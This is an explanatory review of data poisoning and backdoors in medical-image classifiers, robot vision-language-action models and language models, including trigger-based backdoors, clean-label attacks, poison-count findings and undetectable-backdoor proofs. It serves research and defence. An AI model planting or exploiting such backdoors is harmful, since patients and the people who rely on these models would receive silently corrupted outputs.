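# Data Poisoning of Perception Models in Robots and Medical AI

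## What training data does in a perception model, and how it gets corrupted

A perception model is a program that turns sensor data, such as a photograph, scan or video, into a label, outline, detection or movement. Hospitals use these models to look for disease in X-rays and tissue slides, and robots use them to find and handle objects. A model learns its rules from training records rather than from a programmer. These records can be images with labels, scans with outlines, or recordings of a robot doing a task, and mistakes in them can end up in the rules.

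Corrupted data is any set of records that are wrong, whatever the reason. Data poisoning is corruption that someone causes on purpose, by altering or adding records to change what the model learns. Most laboratory work concerns poisoning, but most of the bad data found outside the laboratory looks careless or fabricated. In November 2025, a cybersecurity working group of the US Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of more than 400 organisations, listed both model poisoning and data corruption among the threats to medical devices that use AI, according to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026).

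### How a chest X-ray classifier learns

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) trained a 121-layer network to detect pneumonia using ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with up to 14 disease labels for each image. The team marked every image that had the pneumonia label as 1 and all others as 0, and shrank the images to 224 by 224 pixels. They set some patients aside for validation and testing, which left 98,637 images for training.

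A network of this kind is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. The brightness values of an image go in, and one number p between 0 and 1 comes out: the estimated probability of pneumonia. Training compares p with the label y by means of a loss, which is small where the two agree. Apart from a weighting factor, CheXNet's loss for one image is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

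Suppose the half-trained network gives p = 0.9 for an X-ray that does show pneumonia. With the correct label, y = 1, the loss is about 0.1 and there is little to correct. If the label is wrongly 0, the same output has a loss of about 2.3. The training procedure then shifts the weights so that p falls for this image, and usually for similar images too. CheXNet's training adjusted the weights this way 16 images at a time, going through the whole collection repeatedly. Training seeks the weights with the smallest total loss, which is calculated the same way whether or not the labels are correct.

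To keep the many healthy images from outweighing the few that show a rare disease, the team multiplied the loss of each positive image by the share of negatives in the data, and the loss of each negative image by the share of positives. If one image in a hundred is positive, a positive image counts 99 times as much as a negative one. A healthy chest image falsely labeled as pneumonia would then affect the model's weights far more than a pneumonia image falsely labeled as healthy.

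Rajpurkar and colleagues had four radiologists relabel their 420 test images. But researchers often score a model only against the automatic labels that came with its training data, as Rafferty and Rajan (2025) point out in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. In such a test, a model that has learned the labelling mistakes is marked correct for repeating them.

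### Encoders, fine-tuning and robot models

CheXNet started with weights from a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The team then trained it further on X-rays, a step called fine-tuning.

Most of the layers in an image network form the encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers called features. In the widely used network ResNet-50, the list has 2,048 entries. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) compares ways of building a classifier on such lists. *RadJEPA* (2026), which presents an encoder for chest X-rays, uses the simplest of these. The developer freezes the encoder f, computes h = f(x) for each image x, and trains only a table of weights W that converts h into a probability for each disease. The developer therefore does not handle the records used to train f.

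Developers can build on an encoder that others have trained. The public encoder RAD-DINO learned from about 834,000 X-rays from public datasets. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes a system that drafts radiology reports using a version of RAD-DINO that was trained further on another collection and then frozen. If a fault from the public X-rays survived the extra training, the reporting system would inherit it.

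Robots increasingly use a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In the usual design, described in *Physical AI* (2026), an encoder turns each camera image into a few hundred tokens (short lists of numbers), a language model processes these with the instruction, and an action module produces a short sequence of movements. The encoder and language model come from a system already trained on web images and text. The developer then fine-tunes the VLA on demonstrations, recordings of a robot doing a task.

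Here the "label" is a movement. Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) train *SmolVLA*, a small open VLA, by mixing each recorded movement with random noise and having the action module predict the difference between the noise and the recording, given the images and the instruction. The trained module can then start from pure noise and gradually turn it into a plausible movement. If the arm in a recording reached for the wrong cup, training pushes the module toward reaching for the wrong cup too.

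### Kinds of corruption

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies deliberate poisoning largely by the attacker's goal. The crudest technique is label flipping, in which the attacker leaves an X-ray unchanged but switches its label from "pneumonia" to "healthy". Flipping many labels at random makes the classifier worse for all kinds of patients until it is useless. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and it usually shows up in ordinary test scores.

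Targeted poisoning affects a few chosen inputs. For example, a classifier might work for every patient except one, whom it reports as healthy despite pneumonia. Some attacks widen the target to a subgroup, such as women over seventy.

A backdoor is a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Suppose some pneumonia images in the training set have a small white square in one corner and the label "healthy". The model still learns what pneumonia looks like from the many ordinary images, but it also learns to associate the square with the healthy label. After training, it classifies scans without the square correctly and labels any scan with the square "healthy".

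In clean-label poisoning, the altered records keep labels that look right. A radiologist checking the files would find pneumonia in images labeled "pneumonia", because the attacker has changed only the pixels, in ways that are hard to notice. This restricts the attacker's method but not the goal, so a clean-label attack may aim to degrade the model generally, cause an error on one patient or plant a backdoor. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned records than those that use wrong labels, but considers them more realistic because the person who supplies an image often can't control its label.

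Training labels can be wrong without an attacker. The labels in the big public X-ray collections come mostly from programs that read the radiologist's report, rather than from people re-examining the image. In one example from Rafferty and Rajan, the labelling program marked a patient as having pneumonia although the report ended "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, looked at images from ChestX-ray14, the dataset used to train CheXNet, and found that the share of positive labels that were correct was mostly 10% to 30% lower than the dataset's documentation stated.

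Findings left out of a report can corrupt labels more than misread sentences do. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, had radiologists review 2,160 studies from MIMIC-CXR, another large public collection. The radiologists found an enlarged heart in 1,080 studies, but the public labels recorded it in 14 of these. Only 55 of the 1,066 misses came from reports that denied the finding. In the rest, the radiologist on duty had not mentioned it, probably because radiologists at an acute hospital address the urgent question and leave out long-standing conditions. The count of misses treats "not mentioned" as "absent" and comes from a selected group of inpatients at one hospital. Agreement was better for fluid around the lungs, though still modest. A developer who fills the blanks with zeros also treats "not mentioned" as "absent",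 and would teach a model that hundreds of enlarged hearts are normal.

Fabricated records describe something that never happened, such as an old X-ray that somebody refiles under an invented patient and diagnosis. Synthetic records can also be passed off as real, as when somebody uploads an X-ray from an image generator as if it came from a scanner. *Navigating the unseen peril* (2024) warns that generative AI could fake single images, entire datasets and even the scientific organisation that supposedly collected them. Developers also use synthetic images openly to fill gaps in their data, which is not corruption in itself. The problem arises when a record's provenance, its documented origin, is false or missing.

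### Attacks on a finished model

Poisoning interferes with a model's training, whereas an evasion attack changes only the input to a finished model, for example by adding faint noise to one patient's scan until the diagnosis flips. The two attacks can look identical from outside. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) illustrates the difference with stickers on a stop sign. Other researchers had made a network trained without tampering misread the sign, but they needed stickers with a specially devised pattern. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose almost any sticker, such as a plain yellow square, because the network learned during training to misread signs that carry it.

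The distinction matters for defence because checking the training data will not reveal an evasion attack. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input. Someone has to get the square onto the scan, or the sticker into the robot's view, unless the attacker chose a trigger that already appears there.

### Early history

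NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a standard classifier of the time, which separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. They calculated where one false record would do the most harm. With 100 handwritten digits for training, a single such record raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they show. Their attacker knew the whole training set, which they call generally unrealistic, and any ordinary test would have exposed the damage. Five years later, Gu and colleagues published BadNets, which NIST counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack. They trained a traffic sign detector on a US dataset of 8,612 images, plus copies with a sticker and a false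 label. The detector misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with stickers as speed limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of that of a detector trained on clean data. When they stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. However, their attacker controlled the entire training process, which gave more power than someone has who can only add records to a dataset.

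### Where bad records enter

Hospital staff and annotators are the nearest source of corruption. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, records clerks, data analysts and research coordinators. All of them add or change records as part of their normal work, and none would need access to the model's code to poison it. The paper describes its attack scenarios as hypothetical, and its estimate that discovery would commonly take six to twelve months is hypothetical too. The list still shows how many people can change the data, and any of them could also corrupt it by mistake.

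*Navigating the unseen peril* notes that many medical image repositories let anyone contribute, so strangers can add to the training data. It also describes "Frankenstein" datasets, which are assembled from older datasets and released under a new name. A developer who uses them may unknowingly train and test a model on the same patients. Researchers have since found published papers that used datasets of doubtful origin from the sharing site Kaggle.

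Robotics models also train on data shared by the public. Shukor and colleagues trained SmolVLA on about 22,900 demonstrations from 481 datasets that volunteers had posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Some task descriptions were leftover placeholders, some said only "Hold" or "Up", and some datasets had no descriptions. The same camera name could mean a view from above, from the side or from the wrist. The team sorted the views by hand and used another AI model to rewrite the descriptions. They report no sign of malice, but they had filtered the datasets by size, robot type, coverage and general quality, and a careful attacker's recordings could pass all of those filters.

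Anyone who controls a web page can tamper with the data that a training set scrapes from it. LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, is essentially a list of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the curators have looked at it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of the set, or roughly 40,000 images, would cost about $60.

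A company that buys its data, pays an outside firm for labels, or uses a ready-made model depends on someone else's checks. In one scenario described by Abtahi and colleagues, a poisoned medical model from a single vendor reaches 50 to 200 institutions at once.

Hospitals can also train a model jointly without pooling their patients' data. In this arrangement, called federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. This is meant to protect patients' privacy, so no hospital can inspect another's scans. A compromised hospital can poison its local records or send a falsified update directly.

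The last way to poison a model is through retraining on field data, which remains possible after the model is in use. NIST gives the example of attack detectors in industrial plants, which operators retrain on recent sensor readings because the plant's normal behaviour drifts. An attacker who imitates a faulty sensor during the retraining period can teach the detector to accept the readings of a later attack as normal. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes such retraining as most exposed when it uses few or no labels. A robot that learned from its own unreviewed recordings would be exposed in the same way.

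### Three measures

The poisoning rate is the share of training records that are poisoned. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without a trigger that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. When measuring it, testers leave out inputs whose true class is already the attacker's target, since a correct answer there would count as a successful attack.

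In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) measured all three on small images of handwritten digits, using 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. They flipped labels at random in one set of runs, and in another they added a white square to some images and relabelled those as zero. The table shows two of their classifiers: logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixel values, and a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees.

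| Classifier | Training data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Clean | 90.1% | – |
| Logistic regression | 20% of labels flipped | 83.0% | – |
| Logistic regression | 5% with backdoor | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| Random forest | Clean | 94.8% | – |
| Random forest | 20% of labels flipped | 94.0% | – |
| Random forest | 5% with backdoor | 94.8% | 100% |

Both backdoored models would pass a test that measured only clean accuracy, and the random forest with a fifth of its labels wrong would nearly pass. The common rule that label flipping shows up in test scores therefore holds better for some models than for others. Averaging accuracy over classes can also hide damage. In one version of the BadNets detector, which used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average clean accuracy fell by only three points, but accuracy on speed limit signs fell from 88%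 to 76%.

The attack success rate is not enough to judge an attack, since a broken model that answers "zero" to everything would score 100% if "zero" were the attacker's target. The results also have to be compared with those of a model trained on clean data. When Gu and colleagues put a yellow square sticker on test signs, the clean detector's accuracy dropped from 90% to 82%, presumably because the sticker hides part of the sign. The accuracy of a detector with a backdoor that made it misread any stickered sign fell to 1.3%. The poisoning accounts only for the gap between 82% and 1.3%.

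The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that an attacker had to poison. Readers need it to judge whether a technician could carry out the attack or whether it would require control of the whole archive. The percentage alone can mislead because datasets differ in size. Five per cent of Khan and Abusaqer's training set is 400 images, while five per cent of CheXNet's would be almost 5,000. In some experiments, the number of poisoned records has mattered more than their share.

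## Theory: how much harm a few bad records can do

### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

An attacker who poisons training data can't set the model's weights directly. They change some records, and the developer's own training then picks the weights. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, write an attack on a single test image as two nested problems:

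Outer problem: choose D_p to minimise ℓ((x_t, y_p), w*)

Inner problem: w* = the weights w that minimise ℓ(D_tr, w)

In the inner problem, the developer trains the model as usual, minimising the loss ℓ over the whole training set D_tr, which includes the poisoned records D_p. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses D_p to minimise the trained model's loss on the input x_t with the label y_p. For example, x_t might be one patient's X-ray, which shows pneumonia, and y_p the label "healthy". For a backdoor, the outer loss would cover all images with the trigger instead of one image. An attacker who only wanted to ruin the model would maximise its loss on ordinary images.

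The poisoned records affect the outer loss only through the trained weights w*, so an exact check of one candidate set requires training a whole model. Attackers therefore use shortcuts, such as assuming that the encoder stays frozen. A simple backdoor, like the stickers in BadNets, needs no optimisation.

### Why a rare cue costs the model almost nothing

If a share π of the records is poisoned, training minimises

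(1 − π) × (average loss on clean records) + π × (average loss on poisoned records)

Even when π is tiny, training can reduce the second term, because a trigger lets the model fit the poisoned records without fitting the clean ones less well. If the two fits conflicted, training would ignore the second term.

Suppose a pneumonia classifier has an input t that equals 1 if the image has a white square in the corner and 0 otherwise. The classifier adds v × t to its score (the log-odds of pneumonia), where v is one of its weights. In clean images t is 0, so v can take any value without changing the output. A poisoned image shows pneumonia and the square but has the label "healthy". With v = 0 the classifier gives this image a pneumonia probability of 0.9, for a loss of 2.3. With v = −5 the probability and the loss both drop to about 0.06. The loss on clean images stays the same, so the total loss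 is lower. Minimizing the total loss therefore pushes v below 0, however small the poisoned fraction π is.

Real networks have no ready-made input for the square, and clean images sometimes contain something like it. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a slightly more realistic case exactly. Their data form two bell-shaped clouds of points, one per class. The attacker takes a share π of one class, shifts those points a distance α in a fixed direction, and flips their labels. The shift is the trigger and α is its strength. The classifier is a single artificial neuron:

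f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The sign of f determines the class. The first part of f is a weighted sum, and the squared part lets the neuron respond to one learned direction u. Seddik and Seddik prove that poisoning changes clean accuracy only in proportion to π², which is one in ten thousand when π = 1%. The larger effects, proportional to π, shift the scores of the two clean classes by opposite amounts and cancel out.

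How strong the trigger has to be depends on whether the neuron can learn a new direction. Without the squared part, the attack's success depends on πα², so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many records needs a trigger ten times as strong. If u lines up with the trigger, success depends on πα⁴, and the same attacker needs a trigger only about three times as strong. The ability to learn new features, which makes neural networks useful, also makes them easier to backdoor. In experiments with small images of digits, clothes and everyday objects, networks that learned their features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate than networks with frozen features.

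The proof assumes that u points along the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik learned u by training instead, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. Their formulas also cap the attack success rate below 100%, with or without feature learning.

### How an average hides a damaged subgroup

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because the test images lack the trigger, but other kinds of poisoning can go unnoticed even when the test set includes the affected patients.

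Suppose a model scores 95% on a test set of 2,000 images, and 20 of those images (1%) come from a subgroup, such as women over seventy with a certain implant. Before the attack, the model gets 1 of the 20 wrong. Afterwards it gets 12 wrong, so the subgroup's error rate rises from 5% to 60%. The 11 extra mistakes lower overall accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, to 94.45%.

That drop is about the size of the random variation between test sets. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N is the number of images. For p = 0.95 and N = 2,000, it is 0.49 percentage points. A hospital that retrained its model and saw this drop would have little reason to investigate.

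Within the subgroup, the change is easy to detect even with only 20 images, because the error rate rises by 55 points and the standard error is about 11 points. But a tester has to think of computing the error rate for that subgroup, and most test sets record only a few characteristics of each patient. A tester who also had a model trained on clean data could compare the two models image by image and might notice the 11 new mistakes. Few testers have such a model, since they would first need to know which data are clean.

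### Does the number of poisoned records matter, or their share?

Collecting more data can protect a hospital if the harm depends on the share of records that are poisoned, but not if it depends on the number. In that case, every extra contributor also gives an attacker another chance to add poisoned records.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones generally trained on more text. The team added 100, 250 or 500 documents to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

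Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial language model, to switch to German after a trigger. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to raise the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For another model, Llama 3.1, they fitted a formula that predicts an attacker would need only three or four more poisoned examples if the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They warn that other formulas might fit about as well.

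The number depended on how the team trained the model. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it ranged from 20 to 90 as they varied the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, and in one fine-tuning experiment nearly removed them. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one attack under one set of conditions.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern from 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples and showed no steady trend with their share of the training data. The share did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, the backdoor tended to activate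 without the trigger. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the one by Souly and colleagues.

These results don't follow from the theory of Seddik and Seddik, although they call the two consistent. In their formulas, an attacker using a trigger of fixed strength must poison a fixed share of the dataset, and so needs more poisoned records as the dataset grows. Their calculation also assumes unlimited data and training that runs to the optimum, so the number of records never appears in it. Real training takes a limited number of steps. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor, which would explain why the number of poisoned records matters, but they haven't tested this.

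### From language models to medical images

Abtahi and colleagues apply the finding to medicine, writing that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, including image classifiers, regardless of dataset size. Extending the finding to image classifiers requires evidence from vision models.

The best test is in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), which studied CLIP-type models, trained to match web images to their captions. The paper held the number of poisoned images fixed and varied the size of the dataset. It measured the backdoor's strength by how similar the model's features became for any two images with the trigger. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong in a dataset of 50,000 and in one of 3 million. With 75, it held up to about a million images and weakened at two and three million. The number of poisoned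 images therefore mattered far more than their share of the dataset. In a separate test, 300 poisoned images in 3 million gave an attack success rate of about 50%.

Their attacks on single images fit the rule less well. Three poisoned records among 3 million made the model give the chosen image the attacker's intended label 40% of the time. In a different collection of 15 million, 15 poisoned records, the same share, succeeded 20% of the time.

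In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) did the reverse experiment, keeping the poisoned share at 1% while changing the size of the dataset. They found no consistent trend in how well the attacks worked. Abtahi and colleagues cite this paper to argue against measuring attacks by percentage. The result supports that argument, but the experiment never held the number of poisoned images fixed, so it can't show that the number alone determines how well an attack works.

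The same paper contains a stronger objection to the figure of 100 to 500. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested six clean-label attacks on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Each attack could alter 500 images, by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. The best attack succeeded 26% of the time and the other five less than 3%. Xu and colleagues later ran the best of the six, gradient matching, with the same share of poisoned images, and it succeeded 79% of the time against pictures of planes. Their attacker knew the network's design, whereas Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged over three designs, two of which the attacker hadn't seen.

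Extending the claim to medical imaging is plausible for backdoors with a visible trigger and false labels or captions, but the claim is wrong as a general rule about image models. Carlini and Terzis used web images, and Schwarzschild and colleagues used small benchmark photographs, so neither tested it on scans. The question matters less for many hospitals because their datasets are small. In a set of 10,000 scans, 250 poisoned ones are 2.5%, which is a lot both as a count and as a percentage.

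### What Abtahi and colleagues measured and what they estimated

Abtahi and colleagues ran no attacks. They collected results from 41 earlier studies and built eight scenarios on them. They present the following as laboratory findings from the literature:

| Type of model | Poisoned records | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (the type CheXNet uses) | 100–500 | 70–95% |
| Vision transformer (a newer type of image network) | 200–400 | 65–85% |
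| Language model, 0.6 to 13 billion weights | 250–500 | 60–80% |
| Agent trained by rewards | 150–300 | 65–80% |

The two rows on images have weak support. For the first, the paper cites only the 2019 journal version of BadNets. It cites the same source for its claim that networks trained on 10,000 images and on a million images both need about 200 to 400 poisoned images. In the 2017 version, Gu and colleagues trained their traffic sign detector on 8,612 images. For the second row, on vision transformers, the paper cites a study from 2018, two years before vision transformers were introduced.

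Abtahi and colleagues also offer an explanation. If training goes through the data three to five times, 250 poisoned samples give the model a total of 750 to 1,250 exposures, which they say is enough regardless of the amount of clean data. But Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 passes, so their 75 poisoned images gave the model 2,250 exposures, and the backdoor still weakened in the largest datasets.

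In one of Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, an insider adds 250 to 300 images to a hospital's archive, and a pneumonia classifier starts to miss the disease in one demographic group. In another, someone alters 500 to 1,000 old transplant records so that an allocation system favours certain centres. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios, low for three and high for none. Their estimated times to discovery, which they say come from expert judgement, range from 3–6 months for a manipulated scheduling system to 3–5 years for the transplant system. Yet one summary in the paper lists a detection time of 6–12 months among its "empirical findings", and a reader could easily quote that figure as a measurement.

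Their proposed defence, MEDLEY, runs several models on the same patients and looks at where they disagree. The models might come from different vendors or be older versions of the same model. A hospital would first record how often the models normally disagree. Staff would then investigate if disagreement rose sharply in one group of patients, or if one vendor's model diverged from the rest. In the example above, a poisoned model that got 12 of 20 subgroup patients wrong would stand out against clean models that got one wrong, but only if someone sorted the cases by subgroup.

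The idea would fail if the same poison affected all the models, for instance through a shared public dataset or encoder. Changes in medical practice and equipment also make old and new models disagree, even when neither is poisoned. Abtahi and colleagues label every configuration "unvalidated" and haven't worked out the cost, the number of false alarms or the extra work for clinicians.

### Why some images are easier targets than others

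Average success rates also hide differences between the images under attack. Xu and colleagues tried to make networks misclassify 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes as each of the nine other classes. They poisoned 1% of the training set and repeated every attack on eight newly trained networks. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average. They worked all eight times for 59% of the combinations of image and false class, but less than 40% of the time for another 17%.

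They suspected that images near the border between two classes are easier to push across it. To test this, they trained 100 networks on clean data, each for 40 passes, and checked after every pass whether the network classified each image correctly. An image's score is the share of these checks in which it was classified correctly. For planes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 images with the highest scores and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. Attacks on one car with a score of 0.999 succeeded 22% of the time, while attacks on another with a score of 0.68 succeeded 90% of the time.

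The score showed differences in vulnerability that the final model's confidence did not. Xu and colleagues compared a high-scoring group of plane images with a lower-scoring one, using attacks meant to get them classified as birds. At the end of training, the clean model was over 99% confident about both groups, but attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the high-scoring group and 91% on the lower-scoring one. The groups differed in how steadily the networks had classified their images during training.

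The gap widened when the attacker poisoned fewer records. With 1% of the data poisoned, attacks on pictures of dogs nearly always worked. With 0.1%, or about 50 images, they succeeded 26% of the time on high-scoring dogs and 66% on low-scoring ones.

Xu and colleagues also wanted to predict which false label is easiest to induce. They started from a clean model and took one training step towards the false label, as if it were correct. The "poisoning distance" is the smallest step that changes the model's answer. Easier labels usually had shorter distances, but for horses, the easiest label to induce had the longer distance.

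The score works best at the extremes. In a random sample of 200 plane images, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, although it was −0.51 for a different attack. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, the pattern did not hold, and the images with the lowest scores were sometimes the hardest to attack. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of images per class. Many medical datasets have few examples of a rare disease, so the score might fail there too. If it does work on medical data, the patients most exposed to a targeted attack would be those with unusual anatomy or borderline findings. Doctors also find these patients hard to diagnose, so a wrong answer would raise little suspicion.

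### A guarantee from partition and vote

Most defences rely on detecting signs of poisoning, so they may miss a new kind. Certified training instead gives a mathematical guarantee that a limited number of bad records can't change the model's answer to a particular input. Levine and Feizi introduced one such method, Deep Partition Aggregation, in 2020.

The developer splits the training set into, say, 50 parts. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part based only on that record's contents. The developer trains a separate model on each part, and the 50 models vote on every new image. Adding or deleting one record changes one part, so it can change at most one model and one vote.

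Suppose 38 models vote "pneumonia" and 12 vote "healthy". Inserting or deleting one record can move at most one vote from "pneumonia" to "healthy". Twelve insertions or deletions can't change the answer, because they leave the vote at 26 to 24 at worst. A thirteenth could make it 25 to 25, and the result would then depend on how the developer breaks ties. Altering an existing record counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part, so the guarantee covers up to six altered records.

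The guarantee holds for any kind of poison, including triggers nobody has thought of yet. But it ensures only that the answer would have been the same without the poisoned records, and that answer may still be wrong. It also requires that the models share nothing an attacker could have tampered with. If all 50 models start from the same pretrained encoder, a poisoned record in the encoder's training data could affect every vote.

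Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of it. On CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks score well above 90%, Levine and Feizi got about 70% with 50 parts and about 56% with 250. With 50 parts, they could guarantee the correct answer for about half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions. The next table applies the arithmetic to CheXNet's 98,637 training images. Its last column gives the best case, in which all the models agree.

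| Number of parts | Images per model | Most insertions or deletions the guarantee can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,973 | 24 |
| 250 | 395 | 124 |
| 501 | 197 | 250 |
| 1,001 | 99 | 500 |

To withstand the 250 poisoned records used in many of these experiments, all 501 models would have to agree, and each would have to learn to read chest X-rays from fewer than 200 images. The method offers almost no protection against careless labelling, because a program that misreads radiology reports puts mistakes into every part of the training data, and all the models learn them.

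### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable in practice. Their attacker is a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer. In the first construction, the company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, like the ones that protect software updates. The model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature, which the company can add to any input by changing it slightly. A tester who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs has no feasible way to find an input on which the tampered model differs from the honest one. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that nobody can forge the signatures.

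The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read all the weights and the training data. It applies only to models with random early layers and a trained last layer. The company tampers with the random numbers and leaves the data unchanged, so an audit of the dataset would find nothing. The proof for this construction assumes that a mathematical problem related to those behind some modern encryption is too hard to solve.

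In both cases the attacker controls the training, unlike a technician who only slips scans into an archive. Poisoned data is hard to detect for a different reason. Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023 that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a backdoor from an ordinary feature that happens to predict the label. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner. A model trained on these images may learn to associate the mark with pneumonia, just as it would an attacker's white square. Any detection method therefore has to assume some difference between triggers and natural features, for example that the trigger is small or that it predicts the label more strongly than any natural feature does.

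## Experiments on medical images

Most of the attacks described so far targeted digits, small photographs or text. Researchers have also corrupted training sets of skin photographs, X-rays, CT scans and tissue slides. Studies of wrong labels usually change only the data and train the model in the ordinary way, whereas backdoor studies usually control the training as well.

### Wrong labels

In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with ten methods designed to tolerate wrong labels. One dataset, PathMNIST, has 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes, including 89,996 training images. In some runs, they replaced a share of the training labels at random. In others, they imitated human mistakes by replacing labels with ones that were plausible according to a separately trained classifier. The table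 shows the best test accuracy of ordinary training and its test accuracy over the last few passes through the data.

| Wrong labels | Accuracy at best point | Accuracy at end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 94.4% | 84.0% |
| 50%, random | 93.8% | 52.3% |
| 90%, random | 13.4% | 10.2% |
| 20%, plausible | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| 50%, plausible | 76.6% | 56.5% |
| 90%, plausible | 20.8% | 15.1% |

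With half the labels wrong at random, the classifier's accuracy reached almost 94% and then fell by more than 40 points. Networks tend to learn the patterns that many images share before they memorise individual exceptions. When random mistakes affect half the images of a class, the correct label keeps 50% of them and each of the eight wrong labels gets about 6%, so the network learns the correct label first and memorises the mistakes later. When 90% of the labels are wrong, the correct label keeps 10% and each wrong one gets about 11%, which leaves nothing useful to learn. Plausible mistakes do more harm at 50% because they are concentrated in one or two similar classes and compete with the correct label from the start.

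Stopping training early can avoid much of this damage, even when the validation images used to choose the stopping point include wrong labels. Ma and colleagues also tested this case, and with half the labels randomly wrong, the chosen model scored 93.0%. The special methods helped most with plausible mistakes. Co-teaching, for example, trains two networks that pick out trustworthy images for each other. With half the labels plausibly wrong, it scored 86.5% at the end of training, against 56.5% for ordinary training. When 90% of the labels were wrong, none of the ten methods reached 30% accuracy.

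PathMNIST has classes of similar size, but most medical collections don't, and random labelling errors do the most harm to their rare classes. Suppose a dataset has 950 photographs of harmless moles and 50 of melanomas, and one label in ten flips. The label "melanoma" then covers 95 moles and 45 real melanomas, so about two thirds of the images with that label are wrong. Of the 860 images labelled "mole", only 5 are wrong. Some methods for training on noisy labels may make this worse, because they keep the images whose labels the network fits early in training, and a network can be slow to fit a rare disease simply because it has seen few examples. Ma and colleagues describe class imbalance as a persistent problem for existing methods.

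Tolerance for wrong labels also depends on the number of classes. In *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology images*, classifiers for whole tissue slides tolerated about 10% wrong labels in a two-class task and 20% in tasks with more classes. With only two classes, a wrong label always gives the opposite diagnosis.

Results on faulty training outlines are mixed. In *Few-shot annotation correction for lightweight retinal vessel image segmentation*, a network that traces blood vessels in the eye changed little until more than half of its training outlines were out of position. In *MPVT+*, a network that outlines liver tumours got worse as the share of faulty outlines rose from zero.

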